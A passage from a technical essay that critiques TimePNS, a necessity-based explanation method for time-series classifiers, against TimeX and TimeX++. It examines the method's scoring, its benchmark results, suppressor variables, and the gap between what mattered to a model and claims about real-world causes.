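A random 0 or 1 has no usable derivative with respect to $\pi$, so the gradient calculation treats the mask as $\pi$ itself. Multiplying the record by $\pi$ would be simpler, but *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* (Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) explains why fractional masks mislead. Suppose a classifier responds to the largest value in a series, and the series has a peak of 6 and a value of 2 elsewhere. If the mask gives the peak a weight of 0.5 and the other value a weight of 1, the masked values are 3 and 2, so the peak still determines the output even though the mask ranks it lower.

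Much of Stage I resembles TimePNS's two main competitors, TimeX, which Queen and colleagues introduced, and its successor TimeX++. All three use the same kind of mask, with the same penalties on size and jumps. They differ in which network processes the altered record. TimeX trains a copy of the classifier on masked records, so the original never has to process unusual input. The copy must reproduce the original's predictions and its internal distances, so that records the original represents as similar stay similar in the copy.

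Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TIMEX++*, object that this requires access to the classifier's internals and that a retrained copy can learn to infer the label from the mask. In their example, every value is 1 or $-1$, and the label depends only on whether the value at one fixed position is positive. An extractor could select any 1 when the label is 0 and any $-1$ when the label is 1. The selected value would then reveal the label perfectly, even though it would rarely come from the position that determines the label. TimeX++ therefore keeps the original classifier and trains another network to make the altered record realistic before it reaches the classifier. TimePNS gives the Gaussian-filled record directly to the original classifier.

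### Stage II: from scores to a gate, and from the gate to a mask

The second stage uses the latent model to refine the extractor:

1. Check whether the Stage I mask preserves the label. If it doesn't, the record's scores are set to zero and it plays no part in training the gate.
2. For each factor $k$ and each time step $\tau$ in a chosen set $\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{eval}}$, set the factor to its reference value, propagate the change with the linear rule and decode the result into a series $X^{\mathrm{cf}(\tau,k)}$. The score is the fall in the probability of the original label (Equation 7):

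$$\Delta p_{\tau,k} = \big[F_{\hat y}(X) - F_{\hat y}(X^{\mathrm{cf}(\tau,k)})\big]_+, \qquad [a]_+ = \max(a, 0).$$

3. Train a gate, a small network that takes the latent series and returns a weight $G_{\tau,k}$ between 0 and 1 for each factor and time step. Multiplying each factor by its weight gives the gated series.
4. Pass the gated series through a linear projection into the mask extractor, which uses it to produce the final mask.

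With 50 evaluated time steps and eight factors, step 2 needs 400 decoded series and 400 runs of the classifier for one record.

The gate minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clf}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{cos}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}$. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clf}}$ penalises the gate if the decoded gated series loses the original label. The other term makes each factor's weights rise and fall with its scores. For one record, it is

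$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}} = \frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\Big[1 - \cos\big(G_k - \bar G_k,\ \Delta p_k - \overline{\Delta p}_k\big)\Big],$$

where $G_k$ and $\Delta p_k$ are the factor's weights and scores over the evaluated time steps, and the bars denote their averages over time. The centred cosine is in effect the correlation between weights and scores.

After training, the gate computes its weights from the latent series alone, so explaining a new record requires no intervention on that record. The record's mask depends on what the gate learned from interventions on the training records.

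### How far the score is from a probability of necessity

Ma and colleagues call $\Delta p_{\tau,k}$, set to zero for records that fail step 1, a soft version of PN. Like PN, it compares the prediction before and after something is removed, but it measures the fall in predicted probability rather than the probability that the label changes. With two classes, a fall from 0.99 to 0.55 scores 0.44 without changing the label, while a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 changes the label but scores only 0.04.

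The condition also differs from the one in PN, where the part that must preserve the label is the same part whose removal must change it. Here the condition applies to the Stage I mask, but the intervention applies to a latent factor that may have little to do with the marked entries.

Equation 7 also cuts off increases, so a factor that counted against the label gets a score of zero, as if it were irrelevant. This is reasonable for a necessity score, since evidence against a prediction isn't necessary for it. But the cut-off turns random errors into positive scores. If a factor has no effect and the calculation is off by $+0.05$ or $-0.05$ equally often, the average score is 0.025. Ignoring signs also causes problems in evaluation. *TIMING* criticises common measures that let positive and negative contributions cancel, and proposes cumulative ones instead.

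The alignment term also discards information about how large the scores are. Suppose one factor has scores of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.60 at three time steps, and another has 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. The centred cosine treats them identically because their scores rise and fall in the same pattern. The gate can therefore give both factors the same weights, although the prediction depends far more on the first. If a factor scores 0.8 at every time step, subtracting the average leaves only zeros, so the factor contributes 1 to the loss whatever the gate does. The same happens to a factor that scores zero throughout, so only $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clf}}$ can separate a factor that is always necessary from one that never is.

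Timing is also a problem, because an intervention affects later steps. Suppose a factor follows $z_t = 0.9\,z_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$ and the classifier uses only the value at step 100. If the factor is changed at step 99, 90 percent of the change reaches step 100, and if it is changed at step 90, 35 percent still does. For changes of equal size, the scores therefore rise gradually towards step 100, and a gate that follows them gives weight to steps the classifier never uses. These weights correctly describe the latent process, where the value at step 90 did influence the value at step 100, but they are misleading as a mask on the classifier's input, because overwriting the raw values at step 90 would not change its output.

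The final mask is thus only indirectly related to the necessity scores. The weights belong to latent factors, the mask belongs to raw entries, and a learned projection connects them. Neither term in the Stage II loss measures the effect of removing the entries that the final mask marks. A mask value of 0.9 means that the extractor would mark the entry with probability 0.9, not that the entry has a PN of 0.9.

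### The error from decoding

The score in Equation 7 includes the reconstruction error described earlier. Suppose $F_{\hat y}(X) = 0.95$. Encoding and decoding the record without any intervention gives 0.80, and the decoded counterfactual gives 0.78. The score is $0.95 - 0.78 = 0.17$, but the intervention accounts for only 0.02 of it, and encoding and decoding account for the other 0.15.

Comparing two decoded series removes the error. With $Z$ for the encoded latent series and $\mathrm{dec}$ for the decoder, the corrected score is

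$$\Delta p'_{\tau,k} = \big[F_{\hat y}(\mathrm{dec}(Z)) - F_{\hat y}(\mathrm{dec}(Z^{\mathrm{cf}(\tau,k)}))\big]_+.$$

This adds one decoded series and one classifier run per record, which is negligible next to hundreds of interventions. Both terms should use the same $Z$, because the encoder returns a distribution and two draws would differ.

The uncorrected score does less harm in training than one might expect, at least in this example, because the error of 0.15 is the same for every factor and time step in the record, and the centred cosine subtracts constants. If three interventions on a factor give 0.78, 0.60 and 0.79, the scores are 0.17, 0.35 and 0.16 instead of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.01, and both sets have the same shape over time.

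The protection fails when decoding raises the probability. Suppose the original record gives 0.80, the decoded record 0.95, and the same factor's counterfactuals 0.93, 0.75 and 0.94. The corrected scores are again 0.02, 0.20 and 0.01, but Equation 7 gives 0, 0.05 and 0. It would also give 0 for an effect of 0.14. The error also makes scores from different records incomparable, and in either case a single score is wrong as a measure of necessity.

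If decoding alone changes the label, the corrected score describes a record that the classifier labels differently from the patient's, so such records are better left out. Another option is to add only the difference between the two decoded series to the original record, as $X + \mathrm{dec}(Z^{\mathrm{cf}}) - \mathrm{dec}(Z)$. An intervention that changes nothing then scores exactly zero, and the record keeps the fine detail that the decoder loses. But the sum could be unrealistic when that detail doesn't fit the altered series.

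### Four replacements in one pipeline

The method and its tests remove things in four different ways.

| Step | What changes | Replacement | Do other values adjust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the mask | raw entries outside the mask | independent Gaussian draws | no |
| Scoring necessity | one latent factor at one time step | a reference value | yes, by the linear rule |
| Training the gate | all latent factors at once | the observed value times the weight | no |
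| Testing the explanation | selected raw entries | depends on the test, Gaussian draws in one case | no |

A result from one row of the table need not carry over to another. Suppose a factor averages 5, currently stands at 5.1, and has its average as the reference value. Setting it to 5 barely changes the series, so its score is close to zero, and the alignment term pushes its weight down relative to other time steps. But a weight of 0 moves the factor to 0, which may be far outside its usual range, and the other factors don't adjust, so a small change in one row has led to a drastic change in another. The gate also brings back the problem of fractional masks that Queen and colleagues described, because it scales the latent values by weights between 0 and 1.

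### Finding planted signals

Ma and colleagues use three artificial datasets from Queen and colleagues, in which the generator puts a class-specific pattern into background noise. In SeqComb-MV, the classes depend on short stretches that rise or fall, each 10 to 20 steps long, as *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) describes. In LowVar, the signal is a stretch with unusually low variance. The third dataset, FreqShapes, has only one channel and 50 time steps. (Gaussian draws are a sensible replacement for LowVar. A constant would itself be a stretch with low variance, and so could put the signal back.)

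All three measures in the next table compare the mask with the entries where the generator placed the signal. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. AUP and AUR are precision and recall, each averaged over all thresholds for turning the mask's probabilities into zeros and ones.

| Dataset | Measure | TimeX | TimeX++ | TimePNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqComb-MV | AUPRC | 0.688 | 0.666 | 0.746 |
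| | AUP | 0.833 | 0.877 | 0.919 |
| | AUR | 0.387 | 0.333 | 0.316 |
| LowVar | AUPRC | 0.867 | 0.896 | 0.919 |
| | AUP | 0.545 | 0.814 | 0.758 |
| | AUR | 0.900 | 0.831 | 0.803 |
| FreqShapes | AUPRC | 0.832 | 0.829 | 0.857 |
| | AUP | 0.722 | 0.743 | 0.760 |
| | AUR | 0.638 | 0.643 | 0.640 |

TimePNS has the highest AUPRC on every dataset. Its AUR is the lowest of the three methods on SeqComb-MV and LowVar, and its AUP on LowVar is below that of TimeX++. The low AUR matters less than it seems to, because AUR by definition equals the average mask value on the planted entries. Halving every value in a mask would halve AUR but leave AUPRC unchanged, since AUPRC depends only on the order of the entries.

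The comparison with TimeX++ is less secure. Liu and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.759 for TimeX++ on SeqComb-MV and 0.891 on FreqShapes, and Zheng and colleagues report 0.947 on LowVar, all higher than the TimePNS scores. On each dataset, the two reported values for TimeX++ differ by more than TimePNS's lead in the table. The results for the other five baselines, including TimeX, match Queen and colleagues' to four decimal places, so Ma and colleagues probably reused them, whereas their figures for TimeX++ are new. A different trained classifier or different settings could explain the discrepancy. The standard deviations of about 0.002 across the five folds don't reflect it, because they don't measure how results vary when another group retrains everything.

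The planted signal is also an imperfect standard for a necessity explanation, because the classifier may rely on only part of it. Queen and colleagues consider AUR less important than AUP because the signals contain redundant information. Ma and colleagues describe the same regions as sufficient and necessary. A region can contain redundant information and still be necessary only if "necessary" refers to the region as a whole. If any third of a rising stretch is enough for the classifier, no single third is necessary, yet a mask that covers the whole stretch gets a perfect location score even though any one third could be removed. Baer and colleagues' finding that location and removal scores hardly agree is another reason for caution.

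All of the main experiments explain a transformer. Liu and colleagues tried other classifiers on SeqComb-MV, and the results changed considerably:

| Method | Transformer | LSTM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.330 | 0.237 | 0.598 |
| WinIT | 0.281 | 0.352 | 0.533 |
| TimeX | 0.688 | 0.130 | 0.702 |
| TimeX++ | 0.759 | 0.405 | 0.782 |

With an LSTM, a network that processes a series step by step, TimeX drops from second place to last, which Liu and colleagues attribute to training that failed to converge. TimePNS's lead on a transformer is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on an LSTM.

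### Removing entries from real records

For real data, Ma and colleagues use three datasets, Epilepsy, ERing and WordRec. (Liu and colleagues' Epilepsy dataset consists of brain-wave recordings from another source and may not be the same one.) They keep only the top-ranked entries to test sufficiency and remove only those entries to test necessity. They report that, on all three datasets, keeping the entries TimePNS ranks highest preserves the classifier's performance best, and removing them damages it most. TimePNS also causes the largest shift in the predicted probabilities, measured by the total variation distance. If the output moves from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.6, for example, this distance is 0.5.

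These results are closer to the definition of necessity than the location scores because they measure how the classifier responds, but they still depend on the replacement. Ma and colleagues follow the occlusion protocol of Queen and colleagues, which hides entries from the transformer's attention mechanism where possible and otherwise overwrites them with values drawn from a Gaussian. A different replacement could change the ranking of the methods, as it did when Zheng and colleagues switched from means to zeros.

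The disagreement-set test compares the methods more directly, using only the entries on which they disagree. Ma and colleagues take the top 25 percent of entries ranked by TimePNS and by a rival, either TimeX or TimeX++, and remove those that both methods chose. The two remaining sets are the same size, so neither method gains by marking more entries. They replace each set with Gaussian draws and measure the absolute change in the probability of the true class. Among records that the classifier labels with confidence, the entries chosen only by TimePNS have the larger effect more often in five of six comparisons (two rival methods on three datasets).

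If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, five or more wins in six would happen by chance about 11 percent of the time. The comparisons aren't independent, because two of them on each dataset use the same TimePNS masks. The measure also doesn't quite capture necessity. It uses the absolute change, so it counts increases as well as decreases, and it tracks the true class, which for a misclassified record is not the label whose necessity is being tested.

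The larger concern is that TimePNS trains with the same kind of replacement. Its Stage I mask learns directly from the original classifier's response to Gaussian-filled records. TimeX instead learns from a copy of the classifier that has adapted to such records, and TimeX++ makes them more realistic before the classifier processes them. TimePNS could therefore do well in a test with Gaussian draws because it has learned where they disturb this classifier, which doesn't require a latent model.

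Comparing Stage I with the fully trained method avoids this objection, because both masks come from the same Gaussian training. Ma and colleagues find that Stage II improves sufficiency on all three real datasets and lowers performance further when the marked entries are removed. This is their best evidence that the second stage helps, but Stage II changes several things at once. The extractor gets a new input from the latent model, the gate has its own loss for preserving the label, and training lasts longer. Any of these changes could improve the mask. The gain in sufficiency suggests that something other than the necessity scores contributed, since there is no obvious reason why those scores would make a mask more sufficient.

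In the single Epilepsy record described earlier, removing the selected half lowered confidence by 0.001 for TimeX, 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS. TimeX++ has no necessity term, yet its result is closer to that of TimePNS than to that of TimeX, so better sufficiency training can apparently remove much of the redundancy by itself. Removing a randomly chosen half would have been a useful comparison, because losing any half of a record might disturb the classifier.

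### Tests that would isolate the latent counterfactuals

None of these experiments separates the contribution of the latent counterfactuals from that of everything around them. A few changes to the method would do so:

- **Switch off the alignment term.** With $\lambda_{\mathrm{cos}} = 0$, the gate and its connection to the extractor remain, but the scores have no influence. If the masks are just as good, the scores weren't the reason for the improvement.
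- **Shuffle each factor's scores over time.** The gate then has targets with the same range of values but no information about when a factor mattered.
- **Train the mask on removal directly.** One can add the average of $F_{\hat y}\big((1-M)\odot X + M\odot b\big)$ to the Stage I loss, so that the extractor is penalised when the label survives the removal of the marked part. This needs no latent model and no interventions on factors.
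- **Leave the other factors unchanged after each intervention.** This keeps the latent model but removes the propagation, so any loss in quality measures what the learned dependencies contribute. Running the method with exact propagation would show the cost of linearising.

Direct removal seems to me the comparison that matters most, 

because it is the simplest rival to the whole latent apparatus. The counterfactual network of Zheng and colleagues already links masks and label changes in a similar way. On their ECG data, masks covering 8 percent of the entries on average let it reach the target label in 85 percent of records. On FreqShapes, the figures were 21 and 97 percent. This success rate is not a PN, but it does involve the final mask itself.

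The evaluation needs replacements that played no part in training, such as segments from other records of a known class, and more than one type of classifier. It would also help to test the method on a classifier whose workings are known, such as the points classifier from the ECG example, which one could program in a few lines and run on artificial records. Only the rise is necessary for that classifier's label, so a mask that marks the rise and the fall equally would be wrong, even though it would get a perfect location score if the planted signal included both.

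## What mattered to the model and what causes events in the world

Suppose a removal test gives the ST segments of a patient's ECG a high necessity score for the label "infarction". A reader could take that score as support for three different claims:

- The model claim: replacing the ST segments under a stated protocol changes the classifier's output.
- The latent-process claim: in the learned latent process, a different value of this factor would have led to different later values.
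- The world claim: changing this thing in the patient would have changed whether the infarction happened.

Anyone with access to the classifier can run it to check the model claim. The latent-process claim is about equations that a network has learned, so it can be true even if those equations describe hearts badly. The world claim is about a person, and running the classifier cannot test it.

TimePNS measures how much the classifier's probability falls when a patient's record is altered. If the learned equations are wrong, this measurement still describes how the classifier responds to the altered record, but that record is not the one the patient would have produced.

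Ma and colleagues define PN on the classifier's label throughout, so their definitions support only claims about what mattered to the model. But their wording suggests a broader claim, because they write $do(M)$ for overwriting entries in an array and say that practitioners need to find the time steps responsible for an output "in order to support timely intervention". If "intervention" means treating a patient, supporting it requires a claim about what causes events in the world.

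### From the edited trace to the heart

People rarely spell out the step from the model claim to the world claim. It would need an argument like this:

1. Replacing the raised ST segments changes the output from "infarction" to "normal".
2. The classifier is accurate, so its output shows whether the patient has an infarction.
3. Replacing the segments in the record amounts to changing the heart.
4. The replacement values are what the record would otherwise have contained.
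5. Therefore, without the ST elevation, the patient would not have had the infarction.

The removal test establishes only premise 1. Premise 2 wrongly assumes that a classifier that is accurate on real records is also accurate on edited ones. Even if the classifier labels every real ECG correctly, its new output of "normal" for the edited trace is a mistake, because the patient still has an infarction.

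Premise 3 reverses the direction of causation. The infarction raises the segment, the electrodes record it, and the classifier processes the recording. Overwriting the recording can change the output, which comes later in this chain, but not the heart, which comes earlier. A doctor may reasonably say she would have doubted the infarction if the segment had been normal, but she is then reasoning from effect to cause. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a genetic condition that affects behaviour. Treating the behaviour can change a model's output without changing the condition.

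Premise 4 fails because the analyst chooses the replacement. A drug trial also compares the drug with an alternative that someone chose, but the experimenter chooses only what the patients receive, and their bodies determine what happens next. When the analyst edits a trace, their method determines the whole altered record.

The classifier's output is also an event in the world, and a claim about what mattered to the model can support a causal claim about that event. If the output triggers an alarm in an ambulance, the alarm may well have gone off because of the raised segments in the trace, and it may change the patient's treatment. It still doesn't follow that the raised segments caused the infarction.

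### A channel the classifier needs but the label does not

The ST segment at least indicates an infarction. A classifier can also depend on a channel that has no statistical connection with the label at all. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use an example of this that goes back to a 2014 paper by Haufe and others. Let the label $Y$ be 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $N$ be noise that is independent of $Y$, here standard normal. The two channels and the classifier are

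$$x_1 = Y + N, \qquad x_2 = N, \qquad \hat y = \mathrm{sign}(x_1 - x_2).$$

Since $x_1 - x_2 = Y$, the classifier is always right. The sign of channel 1 alone would be right 84 percent of the time, and channel 2 alone would do no better than guessing. Statisticians call a variable like channel 2 a suppressor, because it improves predictions by removing noise from another variable. A breathing sensor could be a suppressor for an ECG lead that picks up chest movement. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model may need the patient's age to interpret the reading.

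Take a record with label 1 and noise $-2$, so that $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = -2$. If we replace channel 2 with a fresh draw $b$ from the standard normal distribution, the output becomes the sign of $-1 - b$. It flips when $b$ is above $-1$, which happens with probability 0.84. If we instead replace channel 1 with its value from a random record, the output flips only when that value is below $-2$, with probability 0.08. The channel that is independent of the label therefore gets a necessity score about ten times as high as the channel that depends on it.

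Conditional replacement gives much the same result, so off-manifold inputs are not the cause. When $x_1 = -1$, channel 2 must be $-2$ if the label is 1, and 0 if the label is $-1$. The second case has a probability of 0.88 because it requires no noise. Every conditional draw therefore produces a pair of values that really occurs, and 88 percent of the draws flip the output.

A channel that is independent of the label can have this effect because channel 1 depends on both the label and the noise. Once we know that $x_1 = -1$, we can infer the label from channel 2. Channel 1 is a collider, meaning a common effect of two variables, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) treats suppression and the bias from conditioning on a collider as the same phenomenon.

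The next table compares four changes to this record.

| Change | Does the output flip? | Does the true label change? |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite channel 2 with a fresh draw | in 84 percent of draws | no |
| Overwrite channel 1 with a value from a random record | in 8 percent of draws | no |
| Change the source of the noise before the recording | no | no |
| Change the condition behind the label from 1 to $-1$ | yes | yes |

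Changing the source of the noise does not change the output, because the new noise enters both channels and cancels out. Overwriting channel 2 in the stored file changes the noise in only that channel, so it no longer cancels out. A value in channel 2 can therefore have a high necessity score even though the physical quantity it measures affects neither the output nor the label.

Averaged over all records, the two channels rank in a more sensible order. Replacing channel 1 flips the output in 50 percent of cases, and replacing channel 2 in 24 percent. Wilming and colleagues derive formulas for several popular methods, including permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature across records raises a model's squared error. With the classifier's weights scaled to length 1, their formula gives 2.4 for channel 1 and 1.0 for channel 2. The suppressor also scores above zero in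 their formula for pixel flipping, an occlusion test for images. Haufe and colleagues list further methods with this property, including counterfactual explanations and both marginal and conditional SHAP.

The score of 0.84 is an error if importance means statistical dependence between a feature and the label, as it does in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). One remedy for linear models is to score each channel by its covariance with the model's output instead of by its weight. Here the covariance is 1 for channel 1 and 0 for channel 2. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extend this idea to nonlinear models by applying a similar conversion to a local linear approximation. On their benchmark, the new method highlighted suppressors less than other methods did.

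However, the score of 0.84 is correct as support for the claim about the model, and is misleading only when someone reads it as information about the label. If the sensor for channel 2 fails and delivers unrelated noise with the same distribution, the classifier will mislabel 24 percent of records. A score of zero for that channel would have given an engineer no reason to expect these errors.

### What the causal methods establish

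Some explanation methods come with causal results, which should be read for exactly what they prove. *SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides a series into segments that match learned characteristic shapes and computes a Shapley value for each segment. It removes a segment by replacing it with a straight line between its endpoints. The paper proves that the Shapley value equals a conditional average treatment effect, the average change that a treatment causes in a given context. Here the treatment is keeping a segment instead of removing it, and the context is the set of other segments that remain.

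Huang and colleagues state that the outcome is the model's prediction, not the true label, and they call the quantity a "model-level" effect. On those terms the proposition is correct, provided that the classifier and the replacement rule are fixed and the effect is averaged over all combinations of the other segments with the Shapley weights. It then follows almost directly from the definitions, because a Shapley value is already an average of differences between keeping a segment and removing it.

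The result doesn't support the ShapeX paper's contrast with earlier methods, most of which it describes as revealing only correlations. Dynamask also changes the input and reruns the classifier, so its results are equally causal at the level of the model. The replacement rule also affects how well ShapeX performs. On an ECG dataset with known decisive stretches, its average precision (AUP) was 0.840 with straight lines as replacements and 0.774 with zeros.

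Yan and Wang go further with CounTS, the method behind their sleep example. Let $x$ be the breathing signal, $y$ the sleep stage, $z$ a learned representation of the signal, and $u$ the confounders, which are variables such as age that affect both breathing and sleep. Their identification theorem is

$$p\big(y \mid do(x = x'),\, u\big) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x',\, u)}\big[p(y \mid z, u)\big].$$

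The left side is the probability of a sleep stage after an intervention on breathing. The right side contains no intervention, so one can calculate it from the distributions that CounTS learns. The proof first averages over $z$. It then assumes that the signal affects the sleep stage only through $z$, so the signal no longer matters once $z$ is fixed. Finally, when the confounders are known, setting $x$ or $z$ to a value gives the same probabilities as observing that value.

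The theorem is valid, but it assumes that breathing causes the sleep stage. This is true of the network inside CounTS, which calculates the stage from the breathing signal. In a sleeping person, the influence probably runs mostly the other way. Suppose a person spends half the night in deep sleep and half awake, and breathes regularly 90 percent of the time in deep sleep and 20 percent of the time when awake. With no confounders and $z = x$, the formula gives a probability of deep sleep of 0.82 if we make the breathing regular and 0.11 if we make it irregular. But if the sleep stage alone determines the breathing, using a machine to enforce regular breathing leaves the probability at 0.50. Both causal directions fit the same data, so we can't tell from the data which answer is right.

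The theorem also assumes that the distribution of this person's confounders is known. CounTS has to learn that distribution without observing all the confounders. If a sleeping pill affects both breathing and sleep but the learned $u$ doesn't capture it, the calculation will attribute some of the pill's effect to breathing.

Yan and Wang's experiments test something narrower than the theorem. In the sleep data, they take two consecutive 30-second segments and look for an altered signal that changes the predicted stage of only the second. They then divide the change in the second segment's signal by the change in the first segment's, which should ideally be zero. The average ratio is 1.34 for CounTS and 1.18 for the best competitor. CounTS does better, but a ratio of 1.34 means that it still changes the first segment about three quarters as much as the second. The experiments measure how well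 CounTS edits signals and do not involve changing anyone's breathing.

A causal latent model can also narrow the gap. Suppose TimePNS recovered the signal $Y$ and the noise $N$ in the suppressor example as separate factors. Changing the noise factor would shift both channels equally, so its necessity score would be 0. Changing the signal factor from 1 to $-1$ would flip the output. These scores match the effects of changing the real sources, a clear advantage over overwriting one raw channel at a time.

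Turning the scores into a mask would reintroduce the problem. In the record with noise $-2$, keeping channel 2 and replacing channel 1 preserves the label in 92 percent of draws, while doing the reverse preserves it in only 16 percent. A small sufficient mask for this record would therefore mark channel 2, the suppressor.

Inferring what causes events in the world from such a latent model requires several more premises. The learned factors must be the real ones, which requires at least the conditions of IDOL's theorem, and the mechanisms must give the right counterfactual for this individual. It must also be possible to change the factor in the patient as the model does. For example, a factor for the height of the ST segment is easy to set to zero in a computer, but lowering the segment in a patient may require restoring blood flow, which changes much else.

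The event itself must also be part of the causal model. TimePNS has no variable for the infarction unless one of its latent factors represents it. Without that variable, even a perfect version could show only what the trace and the label would have been. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff place the disease before the signal in their causal model, but the effect they calculate is on the classifier's output.

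### Necessity for real events

Establishing PN for an illness requires data about people and assumptions about how they would have responded. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025) set out those assumptions in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*. Let $p_1$ be the probability of illness with exposure and $p_0$ the probability without it. The risk ratio is $\mathrm{RR} = p_1/p_0$.

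The first assumption is that there is no confounding, which a randomised experiment ensures. PN then equals the share of people who fall ill only if exposed, divided by $p_1$. The second assumption is monotonicity, which means that exposure never protects anyone. Everyone who would fall ill without exposure would then also fall ill with it, so the share who fall ill only if exposed is $p_1 - p_0$. Hence

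$$\mathrm{PN} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{\mathrm{RR} - 1}{\mathrm{RR}}.$$

In the earlier chemical example, 40 percent of exposed people and 10 percent of unexposed people fell ill, so the risk ratio is 4 and PN is 0.75, as before. A risk ratio of 2 gives a PN of 0.5, which explains why a federal court in California required a "doubling of the risk" in a 2004 case about breast implants and cancer.

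Without monotonicity, even a perfect randomised experiment gives only bounds:

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}\right) \;\le\; \mathrm{PN} \;\le\; \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{1 - p_0}{p_1}\right).$$

For the chemical, PN could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1. It would be 1 if the chemical protected the 10 percent of people who would fall ill without exposure.

Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which the simple formula fails badly. Exposure raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.4 in half of a population and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.1 in the other half. Overall, exposure reduces the risk from 0.45 to 0.25, so the formula gives a negative number. Yet at least 60 percent of the exposed people who fell ill would have stayed healthy without exposure.

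They apply their method to a trial with 236 surgical patients, who gargled with either licorice or sugar water to prevent a sore throat from a breathing tube. For patients who used sugar water and had a sore throat, PN is the probability that licorice would have prevented it. Based on data from 233 patients, PN was between 0.73 and 1 at ninety minutes after arrival in the recovery unit. Allowing for sampling error, the 95 percent interval is 0.58 to 1. At the two other times, the intervals start at 0.30 and 0.42, so they don't establish that licorice would more likely than not have helped. These numbers also depend on the chosen alternative, and a comparison with no gargle might give different results.

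For a classifier's prediction, a few thousand draws give a precise PN without assuming monotonicity. This precision doesn't extend to events in patients. Suppose 60 percent of emergency patients with a raised ST segment have an infarction, compared with 5 percent of the others. The risk ratio is 12, so the formula would give a PN of 0.92 for the raised segment as a cause of the infarction. The actual PN is 0, because the raised segments weren't assigned at random but caused by the infarction, and an intervention that changed only the segment would leave the infarction in place.

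### Using and reporting a necessity score

For many purposes, it is enough to know what mattered to the model. Suppose one hospital treats most of the infarctions in the training data, and its machines start every recording with a calibration pulse. If replacing the pulse with an ordinary stretch of baseline changes many of the classifier's predictions, the classifier depends on the pulse. Engineers can see that this needs investigation without a theory of heart disease. The same test shows which sensor failures would be most harmful.

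The test doesn't show *why* the classifier depends on the pulse. The pulse may be a shortcut that happens to be associated with the diagnosis in the training data. It may instead be a suppressor, for example if it reveals how strongly the machine amplifies the signal. *Feature salience* (2026) describes the same ambiguity for watermarks in images and concludes that importance scores alone cannot resolve it. To help distinguish the two, the engineers can test whether the pulse is associated with the diagnosis in the data and measure the classifier's accuracy on recordings from hospitals whose machines add no pulse. The second check isn't conclusive, because a classifier can do without a suppressor if the noise is gone too. In the two-channel example, the classifier makes no errors when $N$ is 0 in both channels, but it misclassifies 16 percent of records when only channel 2 is 0.

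A reader can interpret a necessity score only if the report states the protocol. Here is what that could look like for the ST segment, with invented numbers:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and classifier | one twelve-lead ECG; a named version of the classifier, which gives "infarction" a probability of 0.90 |
| Unit removed | the ST segments of all ten heartbeats in three leads |
| Replacement | ST segments from 200 randomly chosen healthy records |
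| Propagation | none; all other entries keep their recorded values |
| Outcome and threshold | share of draws in which another class becomes the most probable |
| Result | 0.85, with a standard error of 0.025 |
| Same unit, other replacement | 0.20 with segments from patients with pericarditis |
| Other unit, same kind of replacement | 0.03 for randomly placed stretches of the same length |

The last two rows matter as much as the main result because they show how much that result depends on the replacement chosen and the part replaced. For a latent intervention, the replacement entry is the reference value, and the propagation entry shows whether the method solved the equations in full or linearised them. The table should also include the classifier's output on the decoded record before any intervention, and at least one result with a different reference value.

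The wording of a conclusion should match what the protocol tested. After a few case studies, one of them on the outlines of finger bones, Huang and colleagues conclude that "ShapeX identifies truly causal segments". For the finger bones, a more accurate version would be: "ShapeX gave its highest scores to the growth plate region. On average over the combinations of segments we tested, replacing this region with a straight line changed the classifier's output more than replacing other regions did. We did not test whether the region affects how bones mature."
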